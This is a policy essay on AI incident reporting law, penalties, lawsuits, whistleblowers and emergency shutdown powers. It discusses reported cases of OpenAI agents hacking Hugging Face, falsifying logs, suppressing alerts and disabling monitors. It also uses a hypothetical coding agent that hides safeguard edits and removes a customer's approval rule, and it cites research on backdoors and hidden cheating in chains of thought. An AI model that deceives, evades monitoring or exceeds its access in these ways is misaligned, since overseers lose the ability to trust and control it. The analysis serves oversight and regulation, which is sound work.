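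The hardest element is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But the agents lacked the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. OpenAI could also argue that the danger came from the agents' hacking and coordination, and that a few falsified log entries added little.

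California decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He may have been right, but he spoke 16 days before the release of the two detailed reports, which included the evidence of falsified transcripts. The state therefore had to decide whether the law required a report without facts that a good report would have contained.

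### Whether the EU rules required a report

The European duty to report normally depends on a model being on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release its research model. The duty is easier to establish through GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, while the research model ran the rest. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had begun exchanging messages but before they broke into Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model leads "directly or indirectly", so LawAI argues that Sol's part was enough to trigger the duty, and that a useful report then had to include the research model as well.

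The attack was probably not a "serious incident" under the Act's wording. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no serious breach of fundamental rights is on the public record. The only other possible ground is "serious harm to property", and LawAI says "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

The European Commission's guidelines fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Their phrase "related to the model" evidently covers breaches by a model as well as attacks on one, because their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Code, which has a similar provision, is voluntary. OpenAI had signed the Code, and it reported the attack to the AI Office. If it first became aware of its models' role on 20 July, the Code's five-day limit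 ran out on 25 July.

The reduced safeguards do not affect the reporting duty. The Act requires developers to test their models adversarially, so it would be strange if the duty excluded accidents during those tests.

### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

Two earlier incidents show how much reporting depends on the developer's reading of these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Medicare incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal, followed in June. OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach.

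The RubyGems case is arguably a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. The European guidelines do not make clear whether near misses count. A health portal is more plausibly critical infrastructure, but the Act requires a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its operation, and intruders can read a system's data without disrupting it. Neither incident fits SB 53 easily, because the deception clause protects only the developer, and the people at risk were a registry's users and a government's patients.

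If regulators had known of both incidents by the end of June, they could have asked OpenAI why its agents kept reaching other people's systems. But OpenAI could have reported the incidents only if it had noticed them. California Governor Newsom's September order on AI safety refers to agents whose hacking went "undetected for months". A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten such delays in detection.

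### Which events should trigger a report

LawAI would base reporting on events that a developer can observe instead of SB 53's judgements about risk. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, unauthorised access to unreleased weights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a model circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm resulted. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so nobody would first need to count the operations used to train a model. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. California's own proposals include a 48-hour deadline and a wider category for loss of control.

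OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed, and when, makes it possible to try these ideas out.

| What OpenAI's staff found in 2026 | Report due under SB 53 now? | Due date under LawAI's triggers and a 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | No | About 28 May |
| 27 June: agents in a hacking test using an internal service for the same purposes | No | 29 June |
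| 5 July: signs that someone had taken administrator control of that service, which investigators traced to agents | Probably not | 7 July |
| 20 July: evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face breach | No, according to the state | 22 July |

The July deadline is the most interesting. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. To meet the deadline, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and send it to a government. That alone might have helped, though state officials might well have done nothing in four days. The staff who handled the June alert had advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

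The same history counts against triggers that depend on the developer's opinion. LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other event they believe bears materially on public safety. This avoids punishing a company for an honest misjudgement, but in June OpenAI's responders did not think the matter serious enough to stop a test, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to report.

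Observable triggers also have gaps. When Larkfield's agent removed the approval rule at the payments firm, it circumvented the customer's control, not Larkfield's. Under LawAI's list, Larkfield would have to report the event only if the company considered it a near miss or otherwise material. A drafter could fix this by extending the trigger to the controls of anyone who operates the model.

The main objection to a broad trigger is over-reporting. Suppose Larkfield's agents make two million training attempts a month and get past some restriction in one of every 2,000. If each counts as a circumvention, Larkfield must send the state 1,000 reports a month, and the state may miss the one that matters. The law could require a prompt report when an agent reaches an outsider's system, gains control of an internal one or disables a monitor in actual use. For everything else, it could require a monthly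 count with a few random examples. It would also need to treat linked events as one incident. Without that rule, the Hugging Face attack could have produced 700 reports.

A 48-hour limit has a different drawback: a report written two days after discovery will contain mistakes, and SB 53 does not require anyone to correct them. Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times over about two and a half weeks and substantially revised their findings after each return visit. California should therefore shorten the deadline only if it also requires follow-up reports, as the European Code does. These reports could answer the questions that METR wants investigations to cover. According to The Decoder, those questions include which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. LawAI also proposes letting the state compel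 records and testimony, and requiring developers to preserve evidence for five years.

### Fear of self-incrimination and the aviation model

A developer that reports an incident gives the state evidence that its safeguards failed. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination under the US Constitution, though individual employees do. Lawyers often advise both to write as little as possible. The European Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator or claimant could still use the facts in it.

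Aviation regulators faced this problem in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, if the violation was not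 deliberate and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. Airlines must still notify the authorities of accidents.

Some of this would not work well for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are so few frontier developers that most readers could guess which one had lost control of 700 agents. California also has no equivalent of NASA, because under SB 53 the attorney general, who enforces the Act, can also handle the incident reports.

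The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model. An airline generally avoids a civil penalty if it discloses its own violation before the FAA finds it, stops it at once and fixes the cause. An AI law could offer the same protection for near misses and for covert conduct that caused no serious harm, while penalising developers that report late or not at all. The protection should not cover a company that knew of a fault and did not fix it, and it should not stop victims from suing. LawAI suggests a milder version for Europe, in which the AI Office would presume that developers that report all their incidents are acting in good faith, and would concentrate on monitoring them.

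### What voluntary disclosure can and cannot replace

Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from disclosures that no American law required. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts, and admitted in its own report that it could have acted on earlier signals. In September 2026 it published six cases of misalignment in its models. Other developers can use such cases to check their own systems for the same faults. They could not do so if the cases were reported confidentially to a state office. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

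But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to disclose. Six selected cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, and the company does not have to publish later ones. Even in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

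METR's Rif Saurous described to the California Senate the pressure to stay on good terms with laboratories, and the investigators also felt some of it. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from giving outsiders access, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Investigators with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this.

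## What follows a finding and how the duty is enforced

After reporting a finding, a developer still has to decide what to do with the model. Suppose that two weeks before a launch, Larkfield's monitors detect that its coding agent omitted edits to safeguards from its summaries in 48 of 1,000 test tasks. The monitors detect about 80% of planted cases, so the true number is probably closer to 60.

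### Decisions after a finding

Larkfield should preserve the evidence first, because engineers who retrain the agent in a hurry may overwrite the version that misbehaved. It needs to keep that version, the logs, the instructions for each task, the grading records and any staff messages about the problem. Authorities may require this anyway. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything about the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Larkfield should also store the material where the agent cannot reach it. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

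Larkfield should then restrict the agent, even before it knows the cause. It could stop all use, or let the agent suggest edits but not make them. The second option disrupts work less, though a busy engineer might still accept a bad suggestion. The restriction must also cover internal work, especially on the software Larkfield will use to investigate.

The right response depends on the cause. If the agent mistook approval rules for ordinary settings, clearer permissions may be enough. If the graders rewarded tidy summaries, Larkfield has to correct the graders and retrain the agent from a version that predates the fault. But if the same tendency appears in unrelated tasks and no grading error explains it, the agent may have a hidden objective that nobody knows how to remove, and Larkfield should probably withdraw the agent.

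OpenAI followed a similar process in July 2026, after failures led it to suspend internal access to a long-running model. It built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. Limiting access was sensible because tests built from known failures may miss others.

A developer can also test a repair on a small scale. While OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August, it used smaller runs to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards. Larkfield could train one small model with the old graders and another with the corrected ones. If only the first starts hiding edits, Larkfield has good evidence that it found the cause.

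### Why retraining may hide the behaviour

Training can penalise only what the graders detect. Larkfield's agent could improve its score by no longer hiding edits or by hiding them only where the monitors rarely catch them. Both changes earn the same score, so training does not favour the honest one.

Suppose that after retraining, the monitors flag 2 tasks in 1,000. If they still catch 80% of hidden edits, the agent now hides an edit in about 2.5 tasks per 1,000. If the agent has learned to hide edits so that the monitors catch only 5% of them, it does so in about 40 tasks per 1,000. Larkfield can tell which is happening by having people compare the agent's summaries with complete records of its edits in 500 randomly chosen tasks. They should find about one hidden edit in the first case and about 20 in the second.

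Experiments support this concern. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. They then found other prompts that provoked the same behaviour and trained the models against it. This stopped the misbehaviour on those prompts, but the models almost always still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers had planted this fault, and one that a model picks up by accident may be easier to remove. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought.

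Before customers use the agent again, Larkfield should therefore test it on kinds of work the retraining did not include, use a new detection method, and check that the agent's reasoning has not become harder to follow.

Someone outside the training team should make the final decision. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model of Astra's class even from internal use. If Larkfield passes every test but cannot explain why the agent hid edits, it should resume only work in which the agent could not do serious harm, whatever its aims.

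### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model misled users about its actions more than its predecessor did, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

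The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "laziness". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult. Retraining a model to overreach less may therefore make it give up too easily, and correcting that could bring back the overreach.

These facts show that the model sometimes gave users a false account of its work, which would be covert conduct under the model clause proposed earlier. Why it misled them, and whether it had a hidden objective, remain unestablished. Jain gave no failure rates in the interview, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short. The decision was separate from OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models, which the company said did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

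OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* had reported that OpenAI would put the shelved model's base through more reinforcement learning for later versions. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that work, which is unclear, a regulator should ask what OpenAI trained against and which tests it kept out of training.

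OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a launch, but it also set the standard and judged whether the model met it. S. 2938 would not have changed that, because its federal tests have no pass mark.

### Penalties for breaking the duty

A developer can fail to assess its model, assess it carelessly or misreport the results. The three measures treat these failures quite differently.

| Failure | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | S. 2938, if enacted |
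|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | Up to $1 million per violation, if the developer's framework promised an assessment or a required document is missing | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in federal testing |
| Careless assessment | No separate penalty, unless the developer broke its own framework | The same maximum, if the developer was at least negligent | No separate penalty, because the government does the testing |
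| Misreported results | Up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The same maximum for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | At least $1 million a day for withholding material the department needs |

SB 53 makes an exception for a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception would protect Larkfield if it ran sound tests and honestly reported a clean result, not knowing that the agent had recognised the tests. Its defence would be weaker if it had ignored signs of this in the agent's chain of thought.

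Larkfield has annual revenue of $900 million, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about ten hours of revenue. The maximum European fine would be $27 million. Under S. 2938, a violation lasting 90 days would cost at least $90 million. The bill sets no upper limit, but its minimum does not scale with company size. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion, a full year at the minimum rate would cost less than 1% of revenue. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which might worry Larkfield more than any fine.

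None of these penalties appears to have been imposed by December 2026. Congress has not passed S. 2938, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the group could not ask a court to impose them.

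### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws that predate modern AI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance.

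California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these were losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. As of November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

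The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. With two named defendants and 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000. A court might instead count each misleading statement as a violation, which could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. The older law could therefore cost a developer much more than SB 53.

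The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. A commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The inquiry is not a finding that any company broke the law. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

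Consumer-protection law is useful against a company that exaggerates its safety work, but less so against one that makes no promises. A practice can still be "unfair" without involving a false statement.

A negligence claim does not require a misleading statement, but the claimant must show that the company owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty and caused harm. Two of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI allege negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, but the suit concerns harm to chatbot users. The payments firm whose approval rule Larkfield's agent removed would have a harder case, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The firm might have to rely on its contract with Larkfield instead.

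Computer-misuse law fits even less well, although an agent that breaks into a server does what the law forbids people to do. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. An agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that repeated a test knowing its agents would almost certainly break into outside systems. Private parties also cannot sue under the statute over negligently designed software.

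### Whether a warning makes later harm foreseeable

A claimant in a negligence case normally has to show that the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred. Larkfield's 48 flagged tasks would make a later hidden edit to a customer's safeguards easy to foresee, but they would be weaker evidence that Larkfield should have expected its agent to attack a hospital.

California Attorney General Bonta's office similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The 15 states' letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, makes the narrower claim that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. This is easier to prove because it doesn't require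 anyone to have predicted what goals the agents would have.

A warning does not make a company liable for everything that follows. If Larkfield restricted the agent, investigated and retested it with new methods, records of those steps would be its best defence. But records showing that a manager had read about the 48 tasks and launched the agent anyway would damage its case.

This can still discourage candour. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. That gives lawyers another reason to advise developers to test less and write little down. American courts generally do not let claimants use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not cover warnings written beforehand.

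A legislature could keep such warnings out of court, but people harmed by a known fault would then lose their best evidence. It would be better for courts to apply the rule proposed earlier, under which developers count as knowing what proper procedures would have revealed. If Larkfield skipped a required assessment or deleted the results, it would have to rebut a presumption that it knew of the danger.

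### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company ignored a finding or never ran a test. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with any director or officer the report accuses.

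The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that this excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees in other jobs. At Larkfield, the law would probably not cover the release engineer who first noticed a missing edit, or a contractor who graded the agent's summaries.

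Luskin quotes three kinds of critical safety incidents from the whistleblower provisions, and deception by a model is not among them. A researcher who studies only deception might therefore have to show that her work also addresses loss of control or catastrophic harm. Luskin also objects that the harm thresholds are too high and that the law does not explicitly state a right to back pay or damages. The objection about thresholds is partly overstated, since a covered employee can report a violation of the Act without showing any danger of mass casualties.

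Excluded employees still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes that an employer has broken a law. The release engineer could rely on it if she reported that Larkfield had ignored its own framework, but perhaps not if she reported conduct that was dangerous but legal. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which apply to breaches of the AI Act, also cover contractors and former workers. CalMatters reports that California's November panel recommended adding both groups to SB 53. The state should also cover every employee who reports covert conduct in good faith, because the person who notices a missing edit may have no safety role.

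### Emergency shutdown

The November panel also recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. CalMatters reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Under the proposals, which are not yet law, large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

A power that the state can use only after a company refuses would rarely help with behaviour the company has not noticed. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face breach until a week after the attack ended, so the state would have had no refusal to act on. The power would not have been needed for GPT-6.1 Astra either, because OpenAI withdrew it on its own. It would matter most if Larkfield knew that its agent was disabling customers' safeguards, disputed the danger and kept selling the agent.

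Officials should be able to use the power only when serious harm is imminent and the company will not or cannot prevent it. Suspicion of a hidden objective alone should not be enough, because the evidence will often be ambiguous and customers may depend on the system. Officials should also be able to order narrower measures, such as cutting off an agent's internet access or its permission to edit safeguards. OpenAI accepted a similar limit when it resumed training its most capable models without internet access.

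Courts would normally have to review an order after it is issued, since a hearing beforehand could outlast the emergency. American law already allows this in other industries. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop a mining operation that posed an imminent danger to the public. The operator could ask for temporary relief and receive a decision within five days. California could adopt a similar deadline and have each order expire after two weeks unless a judge extends it. The state should have to prove the emergency, but the company should have to show that its proposed fix works before turning the system back on.
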